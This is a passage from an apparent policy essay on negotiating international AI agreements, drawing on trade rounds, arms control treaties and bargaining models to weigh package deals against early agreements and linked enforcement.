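The model allows only two possible deals, which is an important limitation because real negotiators can split the difference. In the usual models that allow this, negotiators who know each other's costs agree immediately. When they don't know each other's costs, some versions produce the same long waits and others do not. Fearon also lists causes of delay unrelated to his mechanism, including complicated subjects, scientific disagreement and the time it takes to build support at home.

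States also have no reason to bargain seriously over terms they don't expect anyone to enforce. According to Fearon, they might then settle for a vague agreement or discuss how to make enforcement possible. If governments agree quickly on a compute cap, it might therefore be only because they don't expect anyone to hold them to it.

### The single undertaking from Uruguay to Doha

Trade negotiators had the idea of a package before they had a strict rule for it. In the declaration that launched the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, governments called the talks "one undertaking", whose elements would move forward together, but this did not affect the result. For several of the agreements, states chose whether to join, and many officials thought this had fragmented the trading system.

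The next negotiation, the Uruguay Round, began in September 1986, and this time the rule mattered. Wolfe records competing accounts of why. One is that governments wrote the rule into the launch declaration to get around demands, led by Brazil and India, to keep talks on services separate. Another is that American negotiators took it up in 1990 to close a complicated negotiation without letting other countries benefit from agreements they had not joined. A third is that the rule became important in 1991, when plans for a single dispute settlement system made it natural to have one set of agreements.

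Agriculture repeatedly held up the round. At a review in Montreal in December 1988, ministers reached understandings on most subjects, but several Latin American governments refused to let these go ahead without progress on farm trade, and the deadlock lasted until April 1989. A meeting in Brussels in December 1990, meant to finish the round, collapsed over agriculture. Governments reached a deal in December 1993 and signed it in April 1994, and it took effect in January 1995.

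The package did combine commitments that members would have been unlikely to accept separately. Many developing countries did not want new rules on intellectual property and investment, but had to accept some to get limits on rich countries' policies on textiles and tropical products. In Europe and Japan, business associations that wanted the parts on services and intellectual property lobbied for the whole package, including the agricultural reforms.

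The United States and the European Community also put pressure on other countries to join by withdrawing from the old trade treaty. A country that stayed out of the new organization would have lost the old treaty's guarantees of access to their markets. This helped to close the deal but left some resentment. Many developing countries found they had accepted rules they could not afford to carry out, and their complaints slowed the launch of the next round of talks.

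That was the Doha Round, which ministers launched in November 2001 under the same rule. It first broke down at Cancún, Mexico, in September 2003. Ministers could not agree on whether to negotiate four additional subjects: investment, competition policy, government procurement and trade facilitation (simpler customs procedures). They were also far apart on agriculture and cotton subsidies. Members restarted the talks in July 2004 by setting aside the first three subjects and keeping trade facilitation. They made the package smaller, as states X and Y did in the earlier example by dropping the third item.

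A second breakdown came in Geneva in July 2008. Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, said that ministers had a list of twenty topics and had moved closer on eighteen before failing on the nineteenth, a safeguard that would let developing countries raise tariffs to protect their farmers from import surges. Lamy estimated that year that members had settled 80 per cent of the matters under negotiation, but Evenett (2013) points out in *The Doha Round Impasse* that under the single undertaking even 99 per cent would in principle not have been enough.

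The WTO's package approach delayed even the easiest parts of a deal. *Some Thoughts on "Single Undertakings"*, a post on a trade law blog, quotes a news story about a WTO meeting in late 2009, where ministers from rich and poor countries complained that they couldn't have the least controversial items until they had an overall deal. Some people were already calling for the round of talks to be broken into smaller deals.

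Members began to reach agreements separately without repealing the rule. They concluded one on trade facilitation in 2013, and at Nairobi in December 2015 they agreed to end export subsidies for farm products. The Nairobi declaration records that many members reaffirmed the Doha mandates and that others did not, because they wanted a new approach. By then, members had in practice stopped trying to conclude everything together. They have since negotiated individual subjects, including fisheries subsidies, on separate timetables.

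### Whether the rule caused the Doha failure

The trade economists Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, in a work Evenett cites, called the single undertaking the "fatal flaw" of the round. Wolfe, writing a few weeks before the 2008 breakdown, argued instead that the rule made agreement easier because members could trade concessions across subjects, and that they would lose this advantage if they abandoned it.

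Wolfe's best evidence is that separate talks on agriculture and services, which the Uruguay agreements required, began in 2000 and in his words "went nowhere". WTO members did conclude separate deals on telecommunications, financial services and information technology in the 1990s, and critics often cite these as models. Wolfe considers them misleading because they were largely left over from the Uruguay Round and did not affect the balance of the whole package. He thinks their early success may even have hurt the Doha Round, because the companies that wanted these deals were no longer pressing governments to finish it.

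Voting would not have been an easy replacement either. If members voted on farm trade alone and one of the largest lost, that member could leave the talks, and it is doubtful whether its legislature would ratify what the others had decided. Evenett reports that Wolfe later blamed the 2008 breakdown on ministers having had too little time to prepare for difficult decisions.

Evenett offers an explanation that does not depend on the rule. He treats the round as a negotiation between industrialized and developing countries, each limited by its domestic politics, and argues that several developments eliminated any deal both sides could accept. Members had accepted that developing countries would make smaller cuts than rich ones, which made the result harder to win support for in rich countries. Exports were growing quickly before 2007 without an agreement, so governments had less need of one.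 Many developing countries had also lowered their tariffs on their own, well below the legal ceilings under negotiation, and cutting a ceiling may do little for foreign exporters if the actual tariff is already lower.

If this is right, separating the subjects would not have produced a large deal on agriculture and industrial tariffs. Later negotiations support this. After 2008, once members stopped insisting on the whole package, they concluded deals on customs procedures and export subsidies but still did not agree on the big tariff cuts.

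Wolfe therefore seems to be right about the hardest subjects, and his critics about the easier ones. The rule probably did not prevent an otherwise available deal on farm tariffs, but it did delay commitments that members were prepared to accept. Holding these back also put little pressure on governments to give in because, in the terms of Fearon's formula, they lost too little from waiting. Successive studies lowered the estimated gains from the proposals, and Evenett thinks this probably affected how policymakers saw them.

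### How long negotiations take

There have been too few large trade rounds to separate the effect of packages from other causes of delay. The first round, in 1947, took six months and had 23 participants, while the Uruguay Round took 91 months and had 123. But the subjects also became harder to negotiate. VoxEU, a site for economic policy commentary, suggests that even rich countries had difficulty measuring trade in services, and that governments may have wanted agreements less after the Cold War ended.

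Researchers have more cases to study among smaller trade deals. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose (2012) studied 88 regional trade agreements made between 1988 and 2009, using news reports to date when each negotiation began and when the parties reached agreement. The talks lasted 28 months on average. They took longer when more countries took part and when the countries came from different regions, and less time when the countries were richer or more open to trade.

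By the study's estimates, doubling the number of countries reduces the chance that talks conclude in any given month by about a third. Talks between countries in different regions are about half as likely to conclude in a given month as talks within one region. Covering services as well as goods made no significant difference. Service coverage is the study's closest measure of how many issues the countries bundled together, but it is a crude one.

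The study is therefore better evidence for limiting the number of states than the number of subjects. It also leaves out failed negotiations, so if talks on broad packages often failed, packages would look faster to negotiate than they are.

*Legislative Package Deals in EU Decision-Making* (Kardasheva 2009) found that about a quarter of EU laws completed between 1999 and 2007 came from package deals, with 244 deals among 973 proposals. These were informal deals between the Council of Ministers, which represents governments, and the European Parliament. The share was 37 per cent under co-decision, in which both bodies must approve a law, and 14 per cent where the Parliament only gave an opinion.

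These packages do not seem to cause delay. A later article, *Package Deals in EU Legislative Politics* (Kardasheva, 2013), found that the two bodies were more likely to use them for proposals that were urgent or distributed money. Kardasheva argues that governments accept a package to get a law adopted on time and keep control of its costs, and in return the Parliament gains influence over some of the EU's most expensive policies. But if lawmakers choose packages for urgent proposals, those laws might have passed quickly anyway.

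Some packages combine many issues within one proposal, as in the deal between the European Parliament and the Council on a directive on services. Others combine several proposals, such as the 2005 package on migration, which covered three funds under co-decision and a fourth on which the Parliament had only an advisory role. In *Time is of the essence*, Kirpsza (2022) examined 599 controversial laws that the EU adopted under co-decision and found that lawmakers finished sooner when they traded issues within one proposal and later when they tied several proposals together.

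This finding fits both the case for packages and the model of delay. People already negotiating one text can trade its provisions fairly easily, but several texts may involve different committees and ministries, and the slowest holds up the others. For AI, the finding would support putting a few closely related commitments, such as reporting and testing, into one text, but not making all the treaties wait for each other. It is only suggestive, because EU governments can outvote each other on many laws, while states negotiating a treaty can always refuse to join.

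### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, has had one of the longest delays. In 1995 its members agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, but they have still not negotiated the treaty. The conference must agree on its programme of work by consensus every year, so a member can block talks on one subject by rejecting a programme that omits another.

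Four subjects became tied together in this way: fissile material, nuclear disarmament, weapons in outer space, and assurances that nobody will use nuclear weapons against states without them. India and others wanted negotiations on nuclear disarmament with a timetable. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, members set up a committee on fissile material, but it met for only a few weeks before the annual session ended, and they did not renew it. From 1999, China insisted on negotiating about outer space at the same time, which the United States refused. China softened its position in 2003, after the conference had lost several more years.

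In May 2009, members adopted a programme of full negotiations on fissile material and discussions on the other three subjects. Pakistan then prevented the conference from carrying it out, mainly because it objected to the fissile material treaty itself, which would ban future production but leave India with a larger existing stock. Linking the subjects therefore explains much of the deadlock before 2009 but less of it afterwards. Since then, separating fissile material from the other subjects would not have been enough to start negotiations, as long as Pakistan could still block them.

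### The high seas treaty

Governments did conclude a package on the high seas, the part of the ocean beyond any country's jurisdiction. In 2011, a United Nations working group recommended that governments address four subjects "together and as a whole": marine genetic resources and the sharing of their benefits, protected areas, environmental impact assessments, and help for developing countries with skills and technology. Many developing countries cared most about sharing the benefits and receiving technology, while the European Union and others particularly wanted protected areas.

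Formal treaty negotiations began in September 2018. The Covid-19 pandemic interrupted them, and governments failed to reach a deal at the August 2022 session, which they had hoped would be the last. Disputes over money from genetic resources continued into the final days before governments settled the text on 4 March 2023. They adopted it on 19 June. The treaty reached the required 60 ratifications in September 2025 and entered into force on 17 January 2026.

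The treaty took nearly five years to go from the first formal session to adoption, and more than fourteen from the 2011 recommendation to entry into force. In the meantime, no state could use its procedure for creating protected areas, even if that state had little interest in genetic resources. But the package gave governments that wanted protected areas something to offer those that wanted a share of the benefits from those resources, and separate talks probably would not have produced all four parts.

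The negotiators also had some advantages over those in the Doha Round. They had four main subjects to settle, compared with about twenty. They sought consensus but could decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote if every effort at consensus failed. They adopted the treaty without needing that vote, but because it was available, a single state could not be certain of blocking the result. Governments that want an AI package could copy this rule, although outvoting the United States or China on a compute cap would achieve little if the outvoted country then stayed out.

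### Delay measured in AI progress

AI can change a great deal in five years. To measure progress, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

At that rate, the length of tasks AI systems can handle would not quite double in the four months before the first item in the six-item model was ready, but it would double between 13 and 14 times in the 4.9 years before the whole package was ready. After even one extra year of negotiation, models could handle tasks about seven times as long.

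These figures are very uncertain, particularly over five years. METR's estimate of the doubling time is 89 days for the trend since 2024, but about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Over 4.9 years, the first gives about 20 doublings and the second about 9. In March 2026, METR corrected its method and lowered some recent models' results by up to 20 per cent. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR also measures how long a task models can do, not how dangerous they are.

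Even at the slowest of these rates, some commitments would be out of date before a package was finished. A hotline would still work, because it depends little on what the models can do. But governments would probably have to revise a list of dangerous abilities to test for. They might also have to revise a compute cap if developers had found ways to get the same abilities from less computation. A milder version of this seems to have happened in the Doha Round. Evenett cites another trade specialist, Stuart Harbinson, who argued that letting some of the talks drag on made the original agenda look less and less relevant.

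Rapid progress might also make governments bargain less hard over some terms. By Fearon's logic, they have little reason to hold out for a slightly better compute cap if everyone expects to revise it within two years. They would have much more reason to hold out over the rules for setting later caps and for deciding who may vote on them, because those rules could last for decades.

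## What an early agreement does to the issues left over

Governments can avoid much of this delay by putting finished commitments into effect while they negotiate the rest. Doing so changes the later negotiations, but people disagree about whether it helps or hinders them. Some expect an early agreement to use up concessions and relieve public pressure, so the hard issues stall. Others expect it to build trust, institutions and technical knowledge that make the next agreement easier.

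The lost-leverage argument follows from the earlier example, in which state X wants to inspect state Y's data centres and Y wants X's chips. Suppose X sells the chips first and hopes Y will accept inspections later. Y gains 5 and X loses 3. Y would still lose 2 from inspections, and X has nothing left to offer in return, so Y refuses. Agreeing to a hotline first is less risky because both states want it and neither gives anything up by opening it. But a hotline also reduces what they lose by not having a wider deal, and in Fearon's model states that lose less by waiting wait longer.

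Public opinion can have the same effect. If voters mainly fear AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, a treaty that stops those attacks might also end the campaign that could have won limits on training.

The stepping-stone argument is that an early agreement can change the numbers in the example. Y may object to inspections partly because it fears that inspectors will steal its secrets. Suppose the two states first let each other's experts watch a few safety tests, and nothing leaks. Y might then put the harm from inspections at 0.5 instead of 2. If it also values proving its good behaviour to X at 1, it will accept inspections without getting any chips in return.

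The issues left over after an early agreement are usually the hardest and might have stalled anyway, so a stall does not prove that leverage was lost. Changes in what governments will accept are better evidence. If the lost-leverage argument is right, a government that got what it wanted early should become less willing to concede on the rest. Negotiators should reuse the first treaty's inspectors, methods or data in the second, and objections that the first treaty resolved should fade, if the stepping-stone argument is right. Both effects can occur in the same negotiation.

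### The nuclear test bans

In 1957 the Western powers would accept a pause in nuclear testing only as part of a package. At disarmament talks in London that June, the Soviet Union proposed stopping tests for two or three years. On 29 August, the United States, Britain, France and Canada offered to suspend tests for one year, with a possible second year. Their paper also included limits on troop numbers, an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, and inspections against surprise attack, and it treated all these provisions as inseparable. They argued that a halt to testing alone would leave both sides free to keep building bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the package, and the talks ended in early September.

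Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, wanted to separate the test ban from other arms control measures. Eisenhower overruled him, and Stassen left the government in February 1958. The following month the Soviet Union, having just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing, which put the United States under pressure abroad. In August Eisenhower offered talks on a test ban by itself, although he still made any long suspension depend on progress in other areas of arms control. The United States and Britain dropped that condition in January 1959.

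The separate talks then got stuck on inspections. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. The atmosphere was much easier to monitor from a distance. In August 1962, the United States and Britain had proposed a ban that left out underground tests, but Soviet negotiators rejected it because it would make underground testing look legitimate.

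The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, changed his position in July 1963. He also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but the Western negotiators would not tie it to the test ban, and he gave way. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In the preamble, the three governments promised to keep negotiating towards an end to all tests. President Kennedy presented the treaty as a beginning, calling it "a step towards peace".

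After the 1963 treaty, it took 33 years to agree on a ban covering all nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about two thirds of their tests after signing that treaty, nearly all underground. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but the 1974 treaty did not enter into force until 1990. Talks on a comprehensive ban between 1977 and 1980 ended without agreement. In January 1991, parties to the 1963 treaty met to consider extending it to all tests, but the United States and Britain blocked the amendment.

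Part of this fits the lost-leverage argument well. Much of the public campaign against testing had been about fallout, including radioactive strontium in children's milk, and the treaty largely removed that worry. The historian Paul Boyer later described the American public as moving from activism to apathy about nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1980. To win the support of his military chiefs and the Senate, Kennedy also promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, which the treaty still allowed.

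The dispute over inspections predates the partial test ban of 1963, so the ban cannot have caused it. Even if the two governments had agreed on between three and seven inspections a year, Kennedy might not have won the two-thirds majority he needed in the Senate. So the choice in 1963 was probably between a partial ban and no ban, and the partial ban at least ended most atmospheric testing. But it did not make inspections any easier to accept, because each government could check compliance from outside the other's territory.

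Governments began serious negotiations on a comprehensive test ban in January 1994. By then the Cold War was over, the Soviet Union had conducted its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and American laboratories expected to maintain old warheads with computer simulations and other experiments. States without nuclear weapons had also gained bargaining power, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was due to expire or be renewed in 1995 and the nuclear powers wanted to make it permanent. In May 1995 its members agreed to do so and adopted a programme that called for a test ban by the end of 1996. This link made it harder for governments to miss the deadline, though the talks had already begun.

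The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996. It is still not in force because all 44 states listed in its annex must ratify it first. India refused to sign, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. The major powers have mostly refrained from testing anyway, so the hard issue left over in 1963 is closer to being settled in practice than in law.

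### From Reykjavik to START

American and Soviet negotiators returned to Geneva in 1985 to discuss long-range nuclear weapons, intermediate-range missiles and missile defences. In January, the two foreign ministers had agreed that these issues would be "considered and resolved in their interrelationship". The Soviet Union's main concern was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's programme to develop defences, some of them in space, against nuclear missiles.

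When Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, Gorbachev offered a package. Both sides would halve their long-range weapons and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and the United States would confine testing of its space-based defences, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to the laboratory for ten years. They came very close to agreeing on the intermediate-range missiles, and outlined limits for each side of 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. But Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory, and because Gorbachev had tied the parts together, they left with no agreement on any of them.

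Four and a half months later, on 28 February 1987, Gorbachev proposed that intermediate-range missiles be "singled out from the package of issues" and made the subject of a separate agreement without delay. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, had argued for breaking up the package at a forum in Moscow that month. He thought that space defences would be easy to defeat and that the Soviet Union did not need to delay missile cuts until those defences were limited.

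The strongest warnings about lost leverage came from the American side. In April 1987, Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger argued that the United States should not give up its missiles in Europe unless the deal also addressed the Soviet advantage in conventional forces, such as tanks and troops. They feared that removing the missiles first would leave Western Europe more exposed and give the Soviet Union less reason to cut its armies.

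Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, a little over nine months after Gorbachev's offer. It banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991. At the signing, Gorbachev called the treaty a "sapling, which may one day grow into a mighty tree of peace".

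Talks on long-range weapons continued, and the two governments signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) on 31 July 1991. It kept the limits of 1,600 and 6,000 outlined at Reykjavik. By then, the INF Treaty had given both militaries three years' experience of hosting foreign inspectors, which START's negotiators could draw on when writing a much more complicated set of rules. Under the INF Treaty, each side had exchanged detailed data on its missiles, sent inspectors to the other's bases, and stationed some permanently outside a missile factory. The agency that the United States had set up to run these inspections later took on START as well.

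But START also had to be separated from missile defences. For almost two years after the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union still refused to conclude START without an agreement on them. Its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, dropped that condition at a meeting in Wyoming in September 1989, but reserved the right to leave START if the United States broke the existing treaty on missile defences.

The third part of the package, space defences, never produced an agreement. The United States accepted no new limits, and in 2002 it also left the existing Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Gorbachev had hoped that Reagan would give way on SDI to get cuts in missiles, and each time Gorbachev agreed to one of the cuts separately, he had less to offer in exchange. This fits the lost-leverage argument, although Reagan had not given way while the package was held together either. The lack of an agreement may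 also have mattered less than Gorbachev once feared, since Congress was limiting SDI's budget and the programme's more ambitious technologies were far from working.

Nixon and Kissinger's prediction proved wrong. In November 1990, NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty that required the Soviet Union to cut far more conventional weapons than the West. The INF Treaty deserves little credit for this, because communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe in the meantime and the Soviet economy was in deep trouble. The same changes helped START, so nobody can say how much of its success came from the INF Treaty and how much from a Soviet government that badly wanted to spend less on weapons.

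### The Trade Facilitation Agreement

In 2011, WTO members tried and failed to reach a small deal separately from the rest of the Doha Round. *Doha Negotiations on Agriculture and Future of the WTO Multilateral Trade System* (Matthews, 2013) traces the attempt to April of that year, when the full package deadlocked again, this time mainly over industrial tariffs. WTO Director-General Pascal Lamy suggested that ministers could at least agree in December on a package for the poorest countries. The package included duty-free access to richer markets and an agreement on trade facilitation, according to *The WTO and the Doha Round* (Hoekman, 2011).

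By July members had dropped the idea. The American ambassador, Michael Punke, told the negotiating committee on 26 July that a small package was possible only if all the major players made "meaningful contributions". According to a report carried by the WTO Center, a Vietnamese trade information service, he complained that members preferred talking about what others could give them, and said that further discussion would crowd out preparations for the December meeting. A package meant to benefit the poorest countries had become another negotiation over what each large economy would contribute.

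An early harvest requires items that all members want and can remove without upsetting the balance of what remains. Matthews found that such items were extremely hard to identify. For example, some governments feared that simpler customs procedures, which seem to benefit everyone, would increase imports more than exports. These governments saw trade facilitation as a concession and expected something in return.

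At their meeting in Bali in December 2013, ministers secured the Trade Facilitation Agreement by adopting it with a set of decisions on agriculture and the poorest countries. One decision protected existing programmes in which developing countries buy food for public stocks at government-set prices. Members agreed not to bring certain legal challenges against these programmes while they negotiated a permanent rule, which they aimed to finish by 2017. This mattered most to India, whose grain purchases risked exceeding its subsidy limit. Roberto Azevêdo, Lamy's successor as director-general, announced that the WTO had "truly delivered" for the first time in its history.

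The trade agreement still had to be added to the WTO's rules, and members had set a deadline of 31 July 2014 to adopt the legal instrument for doing so. India refused, and asked members to postpone adoption until they had found the permanent solution on food stocks. Its delegation complained that they were rushing trade facilitation through while doing little about food stocks. India was acting on the lost-leverage argument, expecting rich countries to lose interest in food stocks once they had the customs agreement. Because adoption needed consensus, India could withhold its consent and bargain with the same concession a second time.

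The tactic brought India a limited gain. After India reached a deal with the United States in November, members confirmed that the protection for food stocks would last until they adopted a permanent solution, and they set a new target of December 2015 for finding one. They then adopted the legal instrument, but they missed the target and still had no permanent solution when ministers met in early 2024. India was perhaps right to worry about what would happen after it gave up its veto. However, the open-ended protection also made delay less harmful to India, as long as its programmes were covered.

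The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement entered into force on 22 February 2017, after two thirds of the members had accepted it. Developed countries had to apply all of it at once, but each developing country sorts the provisions into three categories. Category A contains those it will apply as soon as the agreement binds it (the poorest countries get an extra year). Category B contains those it will apply from a later date that it chooses. Category C contains those it will apply only after a transition period and with outside help to build capacity. This made the agreement much easier to accept for a government with few computers at its borders. An AI agreement could use similar schedules for reporting large training runs or counting chips, but probably not for a compute cap, since a state that chose a late date could overtake the others while it waited.

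After the early agreement, members did not settle farm and industrial tariffs, the hardest parts of the Doha Round. The early agreement is probably not the main reason. Two years before Bali, Hoekman traced the deadlock to 2008 and blamed a disagreement among a few large economies over access to each other's markets. Those economies had failed to agree while trade facilitation was still in the package, so keeping it there longer would probably not have helped.

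### Agreements that start shallow and inclusive

Many international lawyers have argued that treaties, including environmental ones, should begin with mild obligations and almost every state as a member. They argue that states will come to want stronger rules as they discuss the problem and learn from each other. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls this the transformationalist view. Its supporters also recommend deciding by near-unanimity and handling violations through negotiation rather than penalties, which might scare states away.

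Downs reports that he and his colleagues compared two groups from a set of 50 environmental agreements. Fourteen agreements had all of these features when states signed them. Another seven started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted other states over time. The median agreement in the second group was 53 per cent deeper, meaning that it required more cooperation, though Downs calls the scale relatively crude. The difference remained significant after the researchers allowed for the number of members. Nearly a third of the 14 inclusive agreements seemed to have achieved nothing.

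Strong enforcement did not keep newcomers away either. Membership of the seven agreements grew by an average of 308 per cent, roughly quadrupling. This growth is less impressive than it sounds, because a treaty that starts with five members can quadruple easily, while one that starts with nearly every state has almost no room to grow.

In a 2000 article subtitled *Triumph of Hope or Experience?*, Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom extended the criticism of the transformational model. If they are right, governments should not count on a weak AI treaty growing stronger merely because everyone has joined it.

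The comparison is a limited test of early agreements. The two groups differed in membership, obligations and enforcement, so comparing them cannot show which of these mattered. States may also choose shallow treaties for problems they care little about, in which case their reluctance explains the weak start. And Downs was mostly asking how many states to begin with, whereas governments considering an early harvest must decide how many issues to begin with. An early agreement could be narrow in both respects, such as a hotline between only the United States and China.

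The usual case for starting small is that reluctant states weaken the terms for everyone. Downs, in other work with David Rocke and Barsoom, argued that agreements that begin with few members tend to become deeper than those that begin with many. Gilligan (2004) challenged this reasoning in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, using a bargaining model. Gilligan argued that reluctant states need not weaken the terms if members can set their policies at different levels, since an unwilling state can then do less without holding back the rest. The Trade Facilitation Agreement's schedules work similarly, at least on timing.

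Later research partly supports him. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the WTO and the trade treaty that preceded it, cites evidence that agreements with more members were, if anything, deeper when states created them. But it points out that a trade-off could still appear later, as an organization admits more states and cooperation becomes harder. For AI, this would be a reason to settle the hardest rules before admitting many new members.

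Downs also questions whether discussion inside a treaty usually changes governments' minds, and gives more weight to costs and technology. The United States could lead the effort to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals partly because its companies had developed substitutes. Reconnaissance satellites helped arms control by reducing the need for inspectors on the ground. The comprehensive test ban fits this account too, because simulations had made testing less necessary for the United States by the 1990s. Governments can therefore become more willing to accept a second agreement for reasons unrelated to the first.

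Some early agreements also provide little evidence about whether states can trust each other. Downs gives notification of nuclear accidents as an example of an agreement that needs no enforcement, because neither side gains by breaking it. An AI incident hotline is probably similar, except for incidents a government would be embarrassed to admit. Ten years of prompt calls would show that the hotline worked, but would be much weaker evidence that either state would keep to a compute cap when cheating could put it ahead.

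### Where progress continued

The three histories contain five main issues that an early agreement left over, and governments settled only one of them fully by treaty.

| Early agreement | Issue left over | Before the early agreement | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Underground tests | Stuck on inspections | Comprehensive ban adopted in 1996, not in force |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Long-range nuclear weapons | Main limits outlined in 1986 | START signed in 1991 |
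| INF Treaty (1987) | Space-based missile defences | Stuck on laboratory testing | No new limits |
| Trade Facilitation Agreement (2013) | Farm and industrial tariffs | Stuck since 2008 | No comprehensive deal |
| Trade Facilitation Agreement (2013) | Public food stocks | New rules proposed, none agreed | Temporary protection, later open-ended; no permanent rule |

Unlike the other agreements, START was one that both governments still wanted for its own sake. Each had more long-range weapons than it needed, and neither could comfortably make deep cuts unless the other did the same. The United States, however, did not want limits on space defences, and after 1963 both militaries wanted to keep testing underground. Goodwill from the first agreement will not persuade a government to accept a remaining one it does not want. In that case, it matters a great deal whether the other side has kept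 something to offer.

The INF Treaty also helped prepare for START, because its inspectors did much the same job that START would require. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, by contrast, involved no inspections, and the Trade Facilitation Agreement provided little experience relevant to farm tariffs. By this standard, an early AI agreement that let foreign experts observe safety tests, or check declarations about a few data centres, would do more to prepare for a compute cap than a hotline would.

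An early agreement may also reduce public demand for settling the remaining issues. The partial test ban dealt with fallout, the harm people noticed most, and left out underground testing, which they could not see. The INF Treaty also removed the missiles that had drawn huge protests in Western Europe, yet START followed, so losing public pressure does not always stop progress.

Three cases are too few to establish any of this. If a yes-or-no feature has nothing to do with success, and each case is equally likely to have it or not, it will still match the results of all three cases, in one direction or the other, a quarter of the time. Someone who tries four such features has about a 68 per cent chance (1 - 0.75⁴) of finding at least one that fits. Counting the five issues separately helps less than it seems to, because in two pairs, both issues share the same early agreement and the same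 governments.

The cases also don't show what would have happened if governments had held the early item back, which would be the most useful comparison. The closest example is the period from October 1986 to February 1987, when the Soviet Union refused to split its package and got nothing, but this lasted less than five months. Gorbachev's policy changes, followed by the collapse of Soviet power in Eastern Europe, could explain START even if the INF Treaty contributed nothing. The cases are more useful for ruling out strong claims, since an early agreement did not always stop further progress and never produced a settlement of everything left over.

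## Whether commitments depend on one another once in force

Once several commitments are in force, the failure of one can cause others to fail. Governments may link them deliberately, by threatening to stop observing all of them if anyone breaks one. It can also happen for technical reasons. A state that no longer knows how many AI chips its rival has, for example, cannot tell whether the rival is keeping to a training compute cap.

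### Penalties that cover several commitments

No authority above states can make them keep their promises, so they rely largely on the threat that others will stop keeping theirs. Suppose a state gains g a year while both sides observe a commitment, and could make a one-time gain of t by cheating. The other side would notice within the year and stop cooperating for good. The state values each year's benefits at a fraction d of the previous year's, so cheating would cost it g × (d + d² + d³ + ...), which adds up to d/(1 - d) × g. It therefore complies if:

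d/(1 - d) × g ≥ t

If d is 0.8, then d/(1 - d) is 4, and the state complies as long as cheating would bring no more than four times the yearly gain. The table applies this to two invented commitments, A and B.

| Commitment | Yearly gain (g) | Gain from cheating (t) | Future loss (4 × g) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3 | 4 | 12 | Holds |
| B alone | 1 | 8 | 4 | Fails |
| A and B tied | 4 | 12 | 16 | Holds |
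| A and B tied, cheating on B worth 14 | 4 | 18 | 16 | Fails |

If commitment B stands alone, the state breaks it because it would lose only 4 if B ended. If cheating on either commitment ends both, the state would gain 12 by cheating but lose 16, so it observes both.

Now suppose cheating on B brings 14. The state would not break B alone, since it would gain 14 and lose 16. But breaking B would end both commitments, so the state would do better to break A too, gaining 18 for the same loss of 16. The tied pair therefore fails, although A would have survived by itself.

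Governments that knew these numbers would leave B out. But they have to guess, and the gain from cheating can grow after they sign. If B is a compute cap, that gain will probably rise as larger models become more valuable. A pair of commitments that held when cheating on B was worth 8 would fail once it was worth more than 12.

The WTO already allows some penalties of this kind. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) describes how Ecuador won permission to ignore its intellectual property obligations towards the European Union in retaliation for the EU's policy on banana imports. Linking commitments can also sustain a trade across issues, such as inspections for chips, in which each state keeps a promise that benefits only the other. Neither state would keep its promise without the threat of losing what it gets in return.

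### False alarms

So far, the example assumes that a state loses cooperation only if it cheats. But a state could also lose cooperation because inspectors make a mistake, such as taking a permitted use of a data centre for a forbidden training run.

Suppose checks on B give a false alarm in 10 per cent of years, and each false alarm permanently ends everything tied to B. Cooperation may then end even if the state complies, so the weight it puts on next year falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The factor of 4 drops to about 2.6. In the version where the pair held before, cheating on both still gains the state 12, but it now loses only about 10.3, so it cheats. In this example, the pair holds only if false alarms occur in at most 6.25 per cent of years.

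Less frequent false alarms can still do harm. At a rate of 5 per cent a year, the pair holds, but there is a 40 per cent chance that a false alarm about B will end both commitments within ten years, even if nobody has ever doubted that both states were observing A.

A temporary suspension would make mistakes less harmful, but it has to last long enough to deter cheating. If there are no false alarms, a two-year suspension is enough to protect A alone. If A and B are tied together, the suspension has to last seven years, because the state has more to gain by cheating on both and losing B as well as A adds little to the penalty.

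### When linkage adds cooperation and when it moves it

In the first example, tying the commitments together secured B without weakening A. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, explains such cases as the use of spare enforcing power, which is the amount by which the expected loss from punishment exceeds the gain from cheating. A's spare 8 was more than enough to cover B's shortfall of 4.

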